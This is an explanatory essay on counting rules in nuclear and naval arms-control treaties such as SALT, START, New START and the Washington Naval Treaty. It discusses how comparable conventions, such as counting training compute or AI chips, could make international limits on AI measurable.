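# Counting rules in arms control, and how similar rules could make limits on AI measurable

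## What a counting rule is and why a treaty needs one

In arms control, a counting rule is an agreed rule for which items count toward a treaty limit and how much each one adds. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that was in force from February 2011 to February 2026, allowed each country 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. It counted a bomber as one warhead, even if the bomber could carry as many as 20 nuclear weapons.

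New START's negotiators settled on counting each bomber as one weapon because each alternative had a problem. Neither side thought that a bomber carries only one, and the Arms Control Association acknowledges that the number was arbitrary. Its *New START at a Glance* explains that neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers. The bombs and missiles are in storage, so inspectors who counted the weapons on the aircraft on an ordinary day would have found none. Counting each bomber's full load would have included weapons that it hardly ever carries. An exact count would have required opening the storage bunkers, which Russia refused to do, according to US officials cited by the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen in 2010.

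The same situation recurs across arms control. States want to limit something that they cannot see, or that its owner will not show, and so they agree to count something else and to treat the result as if it were the quantity they care about. The arrangement is easiest to see as a sum. If a country has n₁ items of one type, n₂ of another and so on, and the treaty gives each type a value v, then

count = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + …

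Satellites and inspectors can check the n's, the numbers of items, provided the items are large enough to find. The v's need no checking because the parties fixed them in negotiation. Inspectors therefore only have to count the aircraft, and don't have to determine how many weapons belong to each one, which no inspector could do.

A numerical limit is much less useful without a counting rule. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 (SORT) limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each but set no common method of counting them. According to Kristensen, the United States counted the weapons stored at its bomber bases. Russia did not count stored bomber weapons, so the two governments were measuring different things against the same limit.

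Something similar nearly happened at the end of New START. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired. The arms control scholars Lewis and Stein (2026) objected in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that this would keep the numbers but drop the definitions and verification, leaving each side to decide for itself what counted as a deployed strategic weapon. Their example is the Oreshnik, a Russian missile that President Putin can treat as intercontinental or intermediate-range as it suits him. The limit of 1,550 warheads would have remained, but neither government could have shown that the other had exceeded it unless the build-up was enormous.

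### Nuclear weapons and the means of checking them

A warhead is the explosive part of a nuclear weapon, and a delivery vehicle is the missile or bomber that carries it to a target. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can fly more than 5,500 kilometres from a launcher on land, which may be a silo or a large truck. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is launched from a tube in a submarine. Both leave the atmosphere, and each warhead comes back down inside a reentry vehicle, a cone that protects it from the heat. One missile can carry several reentry vehicles, but each holds only one warhead. A heavy bomber is a long-range aircraft that drops bombs or releases cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aeroplanes. A missile is "deployed", roughly speaking, when it is in a launcher and ready for use.

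States check each other's forces in two main ways: national technical means and on-site inspections. National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which work well for observing silos, submarines and airfields but badly for anything indoors. On-site inspections are visits by the other side's officials. New START allowed 18 a year at short notice, and during some of them inspectors picked one missile and counted its reentry vehicles. The host could cover the reentry vehicles to protect design secrets, as long as inspectors could still count them.

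### Four kinds of convention

Negotiators have several devices for turning an awkward quantity into a countable one, and most treaties use more than one of them.

The bomber rule uses an attributed value, which is a number that a treaty assigns to a counted item regardless of what the item actually holds. START I, the US-Soviet treaty of 1991, also assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. Multiplying the number of launchers for each type by the warheads assigned to that type gave an upper limit on the warheads a country could have deployed. New START switched to counting the actual reentry vehicles on missiles but kept an attributed value for bombers. Even the count of reentry vehicles relied on a convention. A vehicle carrying a conventional explosive would also have counted as a warhead, so inspectors did not have to tell nuclear and conventional ones apart.

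A legal definition determines whether something is a counted item. The dispute over the Oreshnik is about a definition, because a land-based ballistic missile is an ICBM only if it reaches a stated range, and New START did not limit those with shorter ranges. The treaty's definitions also excluded bombers that had permanently lost their nuclear equipment, such as the American B-1B. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe of 1990, or CFE Treaty, limited the heavy weapons that armies could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. It depended on definitions more than any nuclear treaty did, because its negotiators had to define a tank.

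A threshold of significance instead sets the amount at which a quantity, or a discrepancy in one, begins to matter. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, uses a threshold called the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. No factory that handles plutonium in bulk can account for every gram, so the agency uses the threshold to set how large a loss its inspectors must be able to detect.

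Last, a deeming clause states in a treaty that something "shall be considered" true, so that nobody has to prove it. Russia ships some of its missiles inside sealed launch canisters. Under Article III of New START, once a canister had left the facility where workers load missiles into canisters, it "shall be considered to contain" a missile until somebody fired the missile or took it out for elimination. Even an empty canister would have counted, and much of the clause's purpose was to make it futile to argue otherwise. Such a clause puts the burden of ambiguity on the object's owner, who then has a reason to clear it up by the agreed procedure.

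### Overcount, undercount and omission

All of these devices let the count differ from the real quantity in three ways. An overcount is a treaty count above the real quantity, as when a missile carries fewer warheads than the treaty assigns to it. An undercount is a treaty count below the real quantity, and the standard example is the bomber rule. Other items are not counted at all. Neither START I nor New START tracked or limited warheads once they were removed from deployed launchers, so thousands of warheads in storage did not count toward any party's total.

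A treaty's counting rules can overcount some weapons and undercount others. For example, a hypothetical treaty might count eight warheads for each missile and one for each bomber. If a country has put only six warheads on each missile and owns twelve weapons for each bomber, the treaty overcounts its missile warheads and undercounts its bomber weapons.

| Item | Number | Attributed value | Adds to the count | Real warheads |
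|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 100 | 8 | 800 | 600 |
| Bombers | 20 | 1 | 20 | 240 |
| Spare warheads in storage | 500 | none | 0 | 500 |
| Total | | | 820 | 1,340 |

The rule overcounts missile warheads by 200 and undercounts bomber warheads by 220. These errors nearly cancel, so the treaty count of 820 is close to the 840 warheads the country has assigned to missiles and bombers, but only by coincidence. If the country scraps half its missiles and buys bombers, the count will fall steeply, but the real force may not. A count that matches the real force in the year the treaty is signed is therefore weak evidence for the counting rule. The count would also leave out the 500 warheads in storage, however accurate the values for missiles and bombers were.

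An overcount is usually the easiest for the other side to accept, because a country with a total of 820 under a rule that only overcounts has at most 820 warheads. The overcounted country uses up part of its limit on warheads it does not have, and may be tempted to fill the empty places, since doing so would not raise its total. An undercount lets a country have more weapons of one class than count toward its limit. Kristensen estimated that New START's counting rule left out about 1,310 American and Russian warheads on the forces of 2010, and he called the rule "fake". He still thought the treaty worth ratifying, mainly for its inspections. He objected to what governments were telling the public, because a ceiling 30 percent below the old one sounded like a 30 percent cut but did not require destroying any warheads.

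That complaint is fair as a criticism of how the treaty was advertised. Whether it also applies to the rule depends on what the parties wanted from it. Both knew how many weapons a bomber can carry, so neither was deceived. An agreed count can be somewhat inaccurate and still be useful, as long as both sides compute it in the same way and neither can add much of what it is meant to limit without changing the count. The bomber rule clearly meets the first condition. It looks weaker on the second, because a country could bring more weapons to a bomber base without raising its total, although adding bombers would raise it.

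The same test helps in judging what a rule leaves out. New START did not count stored warheads, although a country could put them back on its missiles in a crisis, a move that arms controllers call breakout. Instead, the treaty limited what a country would need in order to use them. It allowed 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The Arms Control Association says the higher limit was meant to prevent breakout. The treaty did not limit missiles in storage, but the limit on launchers meant there were few places to put them. These limits restricted how many stored warheads a country could use, but it could still add warheads to deployed missiles that had room for more. In 2010 the United States had many such empty places and Russia had almost none.

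### The vocabulary of AI limits

Governments would like to limit what an AI system can do, but there is no agreed unit for measuring this. Proposals for limits therefore tend to count computation or the hardware that performs it.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, often many billions. In a training run, computers adjust those numbers step by step using a large body of data. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or carry out a task. Both consist almost entirely of simple arithmetic on an enormous scale, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying or adding two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with it, measures the speed of a chip.

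An AI chip is a processor designed to do many of these operations at once. Suppose that one chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that 10,000 of them run at full speed for 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The training compute is then 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 10⁷ = 10²⁶ FLOP. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a regulator who calculated training compute this way from the number of chips and days would get too high a figure. Like launchers, chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count, but their number is only loosely related to the quantity that matters.

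### The position in December 2026

Few of the nuclear and conventional limits behind these examples are still in force. New START expired on 5 February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Lewis and Stein discussed a reported handshake deal to stay within its limits for six months. US officials have denied that any informal agreement exists, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026), though as of late September there was no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable for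 the dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The CFE Treaty no longer operates between Russia and NATO, because Russia completed its withdrawal in November 2023 and the NATO members that belonged to the treaty suspended it in response. The IAEA still uses its significant quantities every day.

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to any limits on it. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. They do not yet use the same term for the subject; the White House text refers to "Super Intelligence" where Beijing's refers to AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something the two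 sides had agreed to establish, and said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development. President Trump said in Shenzhen that he and President Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good. Two months earlier, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he had been reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

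## Choosing what to count: ships, launchers or warheads

Negotiators have to agree on what to count before they can agree on a limit. They can limit a fleet by its ships, tonnage or guns, and a nuclear force by its silos, missiles or warheads. The unit they choose determines what the other side must be able to see to check compliance, and what a country can keep building without breaking the limit.

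Five properties make a unit easier to build a treaty on. It should be visible, ideally from outside the country that owns it. It should be discrete, so that two people who count the same force honestly get the same answer. The number of units should change slowly, so that cheating takes longer than detecting it. The number should also reflect the danger, with more units meaning a greater threat. The unit should be costly to replace with something uncounted, since otherwise a country can stay within the limit and spend the money it saves on the substitute.

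It is hard to find a unit that both tracks the danger closely and is easy to count. A nuclear warhead tracks the danger better than any other unit, but it fits in a van and its owner keeps it hidden. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but the missile inside may carry one warhead or ten.

### Tons of warship

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battle fleets of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy by weight. Its text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set eventual totals of 525,000 tons of capital ships each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The treaty counted any new warship other than an aircraft carrier as a capital ship if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches in calibre. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000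 tons.

The number of ships would have been a poor measure of fighting power, because the capital ships the five navies kept ranged from about 12,600 tons to the 41,200 tons of the British *Hood*. Tonnage followed fighting power more closely, since guns, armour and engines are heavy. But a ship's weight changes whenever it takes on oil or fires its guns, so a limit in tons is ambiguous unless the parties specify what is on board.

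Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on a naval history blog, describes the argument over how to measure a ship's weight. The obvious method was to include a fixed fraction of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions. The American delegates objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and so needed more fuel. For example, if the 35,000-ton limit had included a full load of fuel, an American battleship that needed 5,000 tons of oil would have had 30,000 tons left for the rest of the ship, while an Italian one that needed 2,000 tons would have had 33,000.

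The delegates settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition, stores and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare fresh water for the boilers). No ship ever sailed in that condition, but the definition made the limit fairer because a navy could give a ship a longer range without using up much of its tonnage. Ships already in service kept the ratings their own navies had given them, so the early totals mixed several methods of measurement.

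The treaty had no inspections. Each government told the others when it laid a keel and declared the new ship's standard displacement, length, beam and draft, then declared them again when the ship was complete. A rival could check the length and beam from a photograph and estimate the ship's weight. The draft, which is how deep the hull sits in the water, was harder to verify. In a comment under the article, the blog's author estimates that a navy could hide perhaps 30 percent excess weight by lying about the draft.

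Some navies exceeded the limits, the United States more or less openly. The treaty allowed it two aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, and a separate clause let navies add 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to existing ships. The Americans applied that allowance to the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which they listed at 33,000 tons although the ships displaced 36,000. Japan ignored the tonnage rules when it was convenient, and the blog Naval Gazing calls its *Mogami*-class cruisers probably the worst offenders. A commenter on the blog mentions subtler tricks, such as reclassifying half of a cruiser's ammunition storage as an emergency reserve, but a blog comment is weak evidence.

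In 1932, the British Admiralty judged that it would spot a large excess in tonnage without inspections, and it regarded the small excesses it would miss as marginal (Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). That looks a little complacent if a navy could hide an excess of 30 percent, or 10,500 tons on a 35,000-ton battleship. But nobody could hide a whole battleship, which took years to build, usually in the open. The treaty therefore restrained the number of battleships much more effectively than their size.

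The bigger problem was that smaller warships did not count toward the limits. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to patrol its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept, and the conference gave up on limiting the total for warships below 10,000 tons with guns of 8 inches or less. Navies soon made those maximums their standard cruiser design. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, formally the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, added total limits for smaller ships. It kept the Washington definition of standard displacement for surface ships. Submarines take on water to dive, so they needed their own definition, which left out ballast water, fresh water and lubricating oil as well as fuel.

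### What inspectors would have learned

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces between the wars but agreed on none. Spies and newspapers were enough to count battleships but not to monitor armies and air forces, because a country with conscription can expand its army quickly and a factory that makes airliners can switch to bombers. Inspectors could have monitored them. Britain and France both thought the Allies' supervision of Germany's disarmament after the First World War had worked.

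Britain would not accept the same supervision at home. Its stocks of war material had run very low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried that supervision would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". Seeing this, France might have concluded that Britain's promise to protect it from Germany was worth little. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

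Coe and Vaynman, who are political scientists, call this the transparency–security tradeoff: the access that proves compliance also reveals secrets that an enemy could use. In their model, one country is tempted to arm in secret while another watches it. The first country will not cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the expected gain from one period of cheating. It is the chance λ that the secret programme succeeds, multiplied by the gain G from having the new weapons instead of being caught and punished, minus the programme's cost k. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose. The agreement creates value S by sparing both countries an arms race or a war. The cheater loses its share of S if the programme succeeds, because the weapons are then visible, or if the watcher detects the programme while it is unfinished, which happens with probability τ. The factor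 δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future.

A made-up example shows why units that change slowly need less monitoring. Let S be 2, G be 10 and k be 0.2, and ignore the discount. If a secret programme has a 10 percent chance of success each period, the watcher needs at least a 33 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 5 percent, the watcher needs only 11 percent. A limit on battleships, which take years to build, therefore needs much less monitoring than a limit on an air force that can grow in months.

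A country can raise τ by admitting inspectors, but beyond some level of access, the other side gains more by using what it has learned to attack or to build the right weapons than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum τ that deters cheating is higher than the maximum that is safe, no agreement is possible. Negotiators can avoid this problem by counting something that outsiders can already see. Cheating is then likely to be detected without inspectors, though the unit counted may reflect the danger less accurately. This is the main reason states so often settle for a visible proxy.

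Negotiators can also narrow inspectors' access. During talks on banning intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of nearly any missile-related site at any time. American officials later decided they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 instead gave the Americans access to one Soviet missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones made there.

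The model is less helpful on how much detection is enough. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from seismology. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Coe and Vaynman reply to this kind of point that a government could satisfy its own sceptics with more intrusive monitoring if the monitoring did not expose secrets. That is plausible for sceptics who worry about cheating, but less so for those who oppose the agreement anyway.

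### SALT I: counting silos

Long-range missiles were not always easy to count either. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles on both sides, with extensive inspections to verify the freeze, but the Soviet Union refused. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) trace the failure partly to the Soviet space programme, which used the same boosters and launch sites as the military missiles. A 1962 American intelligence estimate had identified the programme's main facilities, but a satellite photograph of a rocket on a pad did not show whether it was a missile or a space launcher.

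By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites with a lot of equipment, while the military was putting its missiles in hardened silos. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks then produced SALT I, whose Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Article I, which the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* quotes, barred both countries from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based ICBMs after 1 July 1972. A protocol limited launchers on submarines.

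Coe and Vaynman credit this success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the missiles themselves, because a 1971 intelligence estimate attributed the new clarity to differences between the rockets and their launch sites. The two explanations are compatible, since satellites had to be able to find the silos, and a silo had to be something only a weapon would need.

Vaynman and Volpe call this second condition distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. They combine it with integration, meaning how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. When a technology is hard to distinguish, the other side needs closer inspections, which expose more information unrelated to the treaty if the technology is also widely integrated. They applied the two measures to 24 weapon technologies, some of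 which moved from one group to another over time.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | ICBMs since 1970, early satellites: several agreements, some without inspections | Warships, tanks, aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: some agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

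The pattern is suggestive, but the most favourable group contains only ICBMs and early satellites, and the United States and the Soviet Union had other strong reasons to limit both. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the least favourable group, with cyber weapons. Daley instead places the large computer clusters that train AI models somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, because the clusters are big physical installations that draw a lot of power.

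Silos met most of the requirements for a good unit because they were visible, discrete and slow to build. People still argued about what counted as a silo. The Heritage Foundation lists Soviet construction of launch-control silos among the alleged violations of SALT I, and a shaft for a command post can look a lot like a shaft for a missile.

Counting launchers did not track the number of warheads. Both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, using multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. The United States had begun to deploy MIRVs in 1970, so SALT I did not cause the change. But a silo counted once however many warheads its missile carried, and both countries kept adding warheads to a fixed number of launchers. By 1979 the Soviet RS-20 missile had flown with ten reentry vehicles and the American submarine-launched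 Poseidon with fourteen.

### SALT II: counting missiles by their tests

SALT II, signed in June 1979, still counted launchers but created a separate class for launchers of missiles with MIRVs. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) initially limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. Of these, no more than 1,200 could be launchers of missiles with MIRVs, and no more than 820 of those could be on land.

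A satellite cannot see how many warheads are on a missile in a silo, so the negotiators relied on flight tests, which the other side could follow with radar and other sensors. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as having MIRVs, even if the country had also tested it with only one or put a single warhead on some of the missiles. If a launcher contained or fired such a missile, all launchers of that type counted as launchers of missiles with MIRVs, apart from those used for tests and training.

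This rule broke down where launchers of different types looked the same. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two areas in Soviet Ukraine, launchers for missiles with MIRVs stood near similar launchers for single-warhead missiles. The United States wanted to count them all as MIRV launchers, but the Soviet Union resisted counting those whose missiles had no MIRVs. An American paper attached to the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still listed MIRV verification among the unresolved issues. The Soviet Union eventually gave way, and the treaty counts every ICBM launcher in the two areas toward the MIRV limits. Counting by location overstated the number of MIRV launchers, but it spared the two governments from having to agree about each silo.

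To prevent this problem in future, the negotiators required any launcher built or converted after the treaty took effect to show from the outside whether it was for missiles with MIRVs. Projects already under way were exempt. Similarly, the Soviet Union promised to give the 31 Myasishchev bombers it used as tankers visible differences showing that they could not do a bomber's job. In both cases, the owner was responsible for making its equipment distinguishable.

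The MIRV class was still crude, because a missile with three warheads counted the same as one with ten. A country that filled all 820 land-based places would have 2,460 warheads if it used American Minuteman III missiles carrying three each, and 4,920 if it used Soviet RS-18 missiles carrying six each. To stop the numbers from growing further, the treaty prohibited either country from deploying an existing type of ICBM with more reentry vehicles than it had carried in tests by 1 May 1979. The Minuteman III had carried seven in tests, so the United States separately promised to stay at three.

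If a limit depends on tests, countries have a reason to disguise them. A missile could perform the manoeuvres for releasing twelve reentry vehicles but release only ten, which would give its designers much of the data they needed for twelve. SALT II therefore counted each manoeuvre to aim and release a reentry vehicle, whether or not one was released. It also set minimum weights for reentry vehicles on existing types of ICBM, which made it harder to fit more on a missile by making each one lighter. To keep launcher counts meaningful, other clauses banned systems for reloading silos quickly and the storage of spare missiles at launch sites, since either would have let one silo fire several missiles in a war.

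Neither country ratified SALT II, but both observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### The Moscow Treaty: warheads without a counting rule

The 2002 Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, limited warheads directly. Of all these units, deployed warheads are the closest to what governments fear, but they are also the hardest to see and among the quickest to change. Crews can remove bombs from an aircraft in hours. A usable limit would have needed an agreed definition of "deployed" and some access to missiles and bomber bases. The treaty provided neither, so each government applied its own definition.

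Ford (2010), in *The "New START" Agreement*, points out that the limit was a range, from 1,700 to 2,200 warheads, and that the numbers were still classified eight years later. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) says that START, with its inspections, expired in December 2009. Until New START took effect fourteen months later, neither side could check the only limit on American and Russian strategic warheads.

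There was no crisis, probably because neither government much wanted to exceed the limit, so the episode doesn't show that counting rules matter less than their advocates suppose. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, if the disadvantages of cheating outweigh the expected gain, no chance of detection is required to deter it, but no agreement is needed either. Ford similarly thinks that arms treaties in general record decisions the parties were already willing to make. Such a limit is of little use once one party changes its mind.

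The missing rule also made it impossible to say how large the next reduction was. The White House described New START's limit of 1,550 warheads as a cut of about a third. Ford calculated that it was 30 percent below the top of the Moscow range but only 8.8 percent below the bottom, so a country might have had to remove anywhere from 150 to 650 warheads. Even these figures compare totals counted in different ways. The United States had been including the weapons stored at its bomber bases, most of which New START's bomber rule did not count. Part of the American reduction could therefore come from the new counting rule rather than from removing weapons.

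## Assigning warheads to missiles and bombers: START and New START

The START treaty of 1991 had the counting rule that the Moscow Treaty lacked. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 warheads each, with no more than 4,900 on missiles, and to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers each. Article III, printed in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, explains how to calculate these totals. The limits deliberately apply to warheads "attributed to" missiles and bombers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, a copy of the US government's official commentary, a "warhead" in START is a unit of account, so a missile could have more warheads attributed to it than it had reentry vehicles.

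The count starts with launchers, which satellites can see. A deeming clause treats every deployed launcher as containing one missile, even if a crew has removed it. Each missile then counts as carrying the number of warheads attributed to its type. The difficult part was agreeing on that number for each type.

### Existing missiles: an agreed list

A database attached to START listed how many warheads each existing type of missile would count as carrying. The negotiators had settled nearly all of these numbers at the Washington summit in December 1987. According to the Congressional Research Service, the number was usually the most reentry vehicles that the country had tested on that type of missile. It was 3 for the American Minuteman III, 8 for the Trident II submarine missile and 10 for the Soviet SS-18. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s in September 1990, so they accounted for 3,080 of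 the 10,271 warheads in the Soviet total. The American total was 10,563.

START also prohibited both countries from testing or deploying a missile with more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to it. A missile could carry fewer, so the rule might overcount its warheads but should never undercount them. Inspectors only had to confirm that a missile carried no more than the attributed number.

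The Soviet SS-11 was an exception. Some SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles that could not be aimed at separate targets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* explains that the parties agreed to count each of these missiles as one warhead. The 1990 data listed 326 SS-11s, so the exception left at most 652 reentry vehicles uncounted. It did not extend to new missiles of the same kind.

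START continued to count the warheads it attributed to a missile or bomber even after the real ones were gone. Ukraine had sent all its nuclear warheads to Russia by January 2000, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* still lists 526 for Ukraine at that date, because Ukraine had not yet destroyed all the missile launchers and bombers that START counted as carrying them.

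### New missiles: flight tests and the 40 percent rule

START could not list warhead numbers for missiles that did not exist yet, so it took them from flight tests, much as SALT II had used tests to identify missiles with MIRVs. Each missile of a new type counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles with which its owner had tested that type. As in SALT II, a manoeuvre to release a reentry vehicle counted even if the missile released nothing. Releasing decoys did not count, as long as the missile released them in a different way from reentry vehicles.

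A cautious tester could still get a low number. A country might build a missile large enough for eight reentry vehicles, test it with three, and keep the other five places for a crisis. START therefore set a minimum based on throw-weight, which is roughly the load that a missile can send toward its targets:

minimum = (40% of throw-weight) ÷ (weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested), rounded down

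Suppose a new missile has a throw-weight of 3,900 kilograms and the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it weighs 200 kilograms. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 1,560 kilograms, and dividing that by 200 gives 7.8, which is rounded down, so the missile counts as at least 7 warheads. It counts as 7 even if its owner has tested it with only three, and as 8 if its owner has tested it with eight. The rule also covered new missiles tested with a single reentry vehicle, so a country could not make a large missile count as one warhead by giving it one small reentry vehicle.

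The figure of 40 percent was a compromise. According to the official commentary, reentry vehicles take up about half of the throw-weight on modern missiles, and the rest goes to fuel, guidance and the mechanism that releases the vehicles. Some Soviet designs were less efficient, and the Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent so that no missile would count as carrying more warheads than it could. At 50 percent, the missile in the example would have counted as at least 9 warheads, two more than at 40 percent. But the lower figure left some of the capacity of efficient designs uncounted.

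The weight of the reentry vehicle matters just as much. If the lightest one in the example weighed 150 kilograms instead of 200, the minimum would rise to 10, START's maximum for any missile. If it weighed 300 kilograms, the minimum would fall to 5. A designer who wanted a low number therefore had a reason to flight-test only heavy reentry vehicles. To deploy the missile with lighter ones, the designer would have to either leave them untested or test them and accept a higher count.

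The negotiators left open whether the 40 percent rule applied to missiles whose front section, which holds the reentry vehicles, had a fundamentally new design. A joint commission had to agree on whether it did, and until then only the tested number counted. Each country could have no more than two such types, so the exception was small. A missile that had never flown had no assigned number of warheads. If its silo was ready before the first test, the commentary's solution was to declare that the silo held an existing type and convert the silo later.

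Where the minimum was higher than the number of reentry vehicles tested, it also set how many the owner could load. A missile tested with three but counted as seven could later carry seven without breaking the treaty, since all seven already counted against the owner's limit. This made the overcount easier to defend, because the other side had already included the extra warheads in its calculations and would not be surprised by them.

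### Downloading

If each missile type always counted as a fixed number of warheads, a country could not lower its count by taking warheads off its missiles. A Minuteman III with one warhead would count as three, the same as a full one. START therefore let each country lower the number attributed to some existing missiles, by up to 1,250 warheads in total at any one time. This was known as downloading.

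A country that has removed warheads from a missile, known as downloading, can put them back, and the conditions on downloading look designed to make that slower and easier to notice. The United States could download the Minuteman III and two other types of missile. On those two, it could remove at most four warheads per missile and 500 in total. All ICBMs of the same type at a base had to have the same attributed number of warheads, meaning the number the treaty counted for each missile. For a type of submarine missile, that number could differ only between bases on different oceans. An inspector therefore knew from a missile's type and location how many warheads to expect.

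The country also had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles, and install a new one, on every downloaded Minuteman III and on any other missile that lost more than two warheads. But the treaty did not define the platform, so each country decided for itself what to destroy, and the treaty provided no way to verify the destruction.

The Soviet Union had used up much of its allowance before the treaty began. In 1987 the two governments had agreed to attribute seven warheads to the Soviet SS-N-18 submarine missile. In late 1990 Soviet officials announced that they had reduced every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed the old platforms. The United States accepted the new number, but the four warheads removed from each missile counted toward the 1,250. At three per missile, the 672 warheads attributed to SS-N-18s in September 1990 imply 224 missiles. Reducing them would have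 used up 896 of the allowance, leaving 354 for everything else.

The limit on downloading made START's count drift far from the real forces after the Cold War. *New START* (Pifer 2010) gives figures from the last exchange of START data, in July 2009. The treaty attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, which had deployed about 2,200. It attributed almost 3,900 to Russia, where most analysts put the real number at 2,600 to 2,700. The American gap was much larger because the United States had removed more warheads from its missiles than the downloading rules let it subtract. The United States also had 50 silos that had held Peacekeeper missiles until 2005 and still counted as loaded because nobody had destroyed them.

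By the end, the count was a poor guide to how many warheads either country had ready to fire, but a better guide to how many the United States could have ready after reloading its missiles. A cautious Russian planner would arguably want to know the second number.

### Bombers at a discount

START's bomber rules had the opposite bias. They depended on whether the aircraft could carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles, which a bomber can release from well outside enemy defences.

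| Bomber | Warheads attributed to each |
|---|---|
| American, with long-range cruise missiles, up to 150 aircraft | 10 |
| Soviet, with long-range cruise missiles, up to 180 aircraft | 8 |
| Either country's cruise-missile bombers above those numbers | The most cruise missiles that the type and variant was equipped to carry |
| Bombers with only bombs or short-range nuclear missiles | 1 |

The rule for additional aircraft was a concession to the Soviet Union, which complained that counting 10 warheads per bomber left out too many American cruise missiles. An extra B-52G counted as 12 warheads. An extra B-52H counted as 20, even if it could carry only 12, because some B-52Hs could carry 20. In September 1990 the American B-52s with cruise missiles counted as 1,968 warheads, which fits 150 aircraft at 10 each and 39 at 12 each.

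START also prohibited the United States from equipping a bomber for more than 20 of these missiles, and the Soviet Union from equipping one for more than 16. This limited how many cruise missiles could go uncounted. The first 150 American bombers could carry ten uncounted missiles each, or 1,500 in all, and the first 180 Soviet bombers could carry eight each, or 1,440. The official commentary calls the two totals roughly comparable, but this was true only of what the treaty allowed, because the Soviet Union did not have 180 such bombers. Its cruise-missile bombers counted as 792 warheads in 1990. At eight warheads per bomber, that means 99 aircraft, which could carry at most 792 uncounted missiles.

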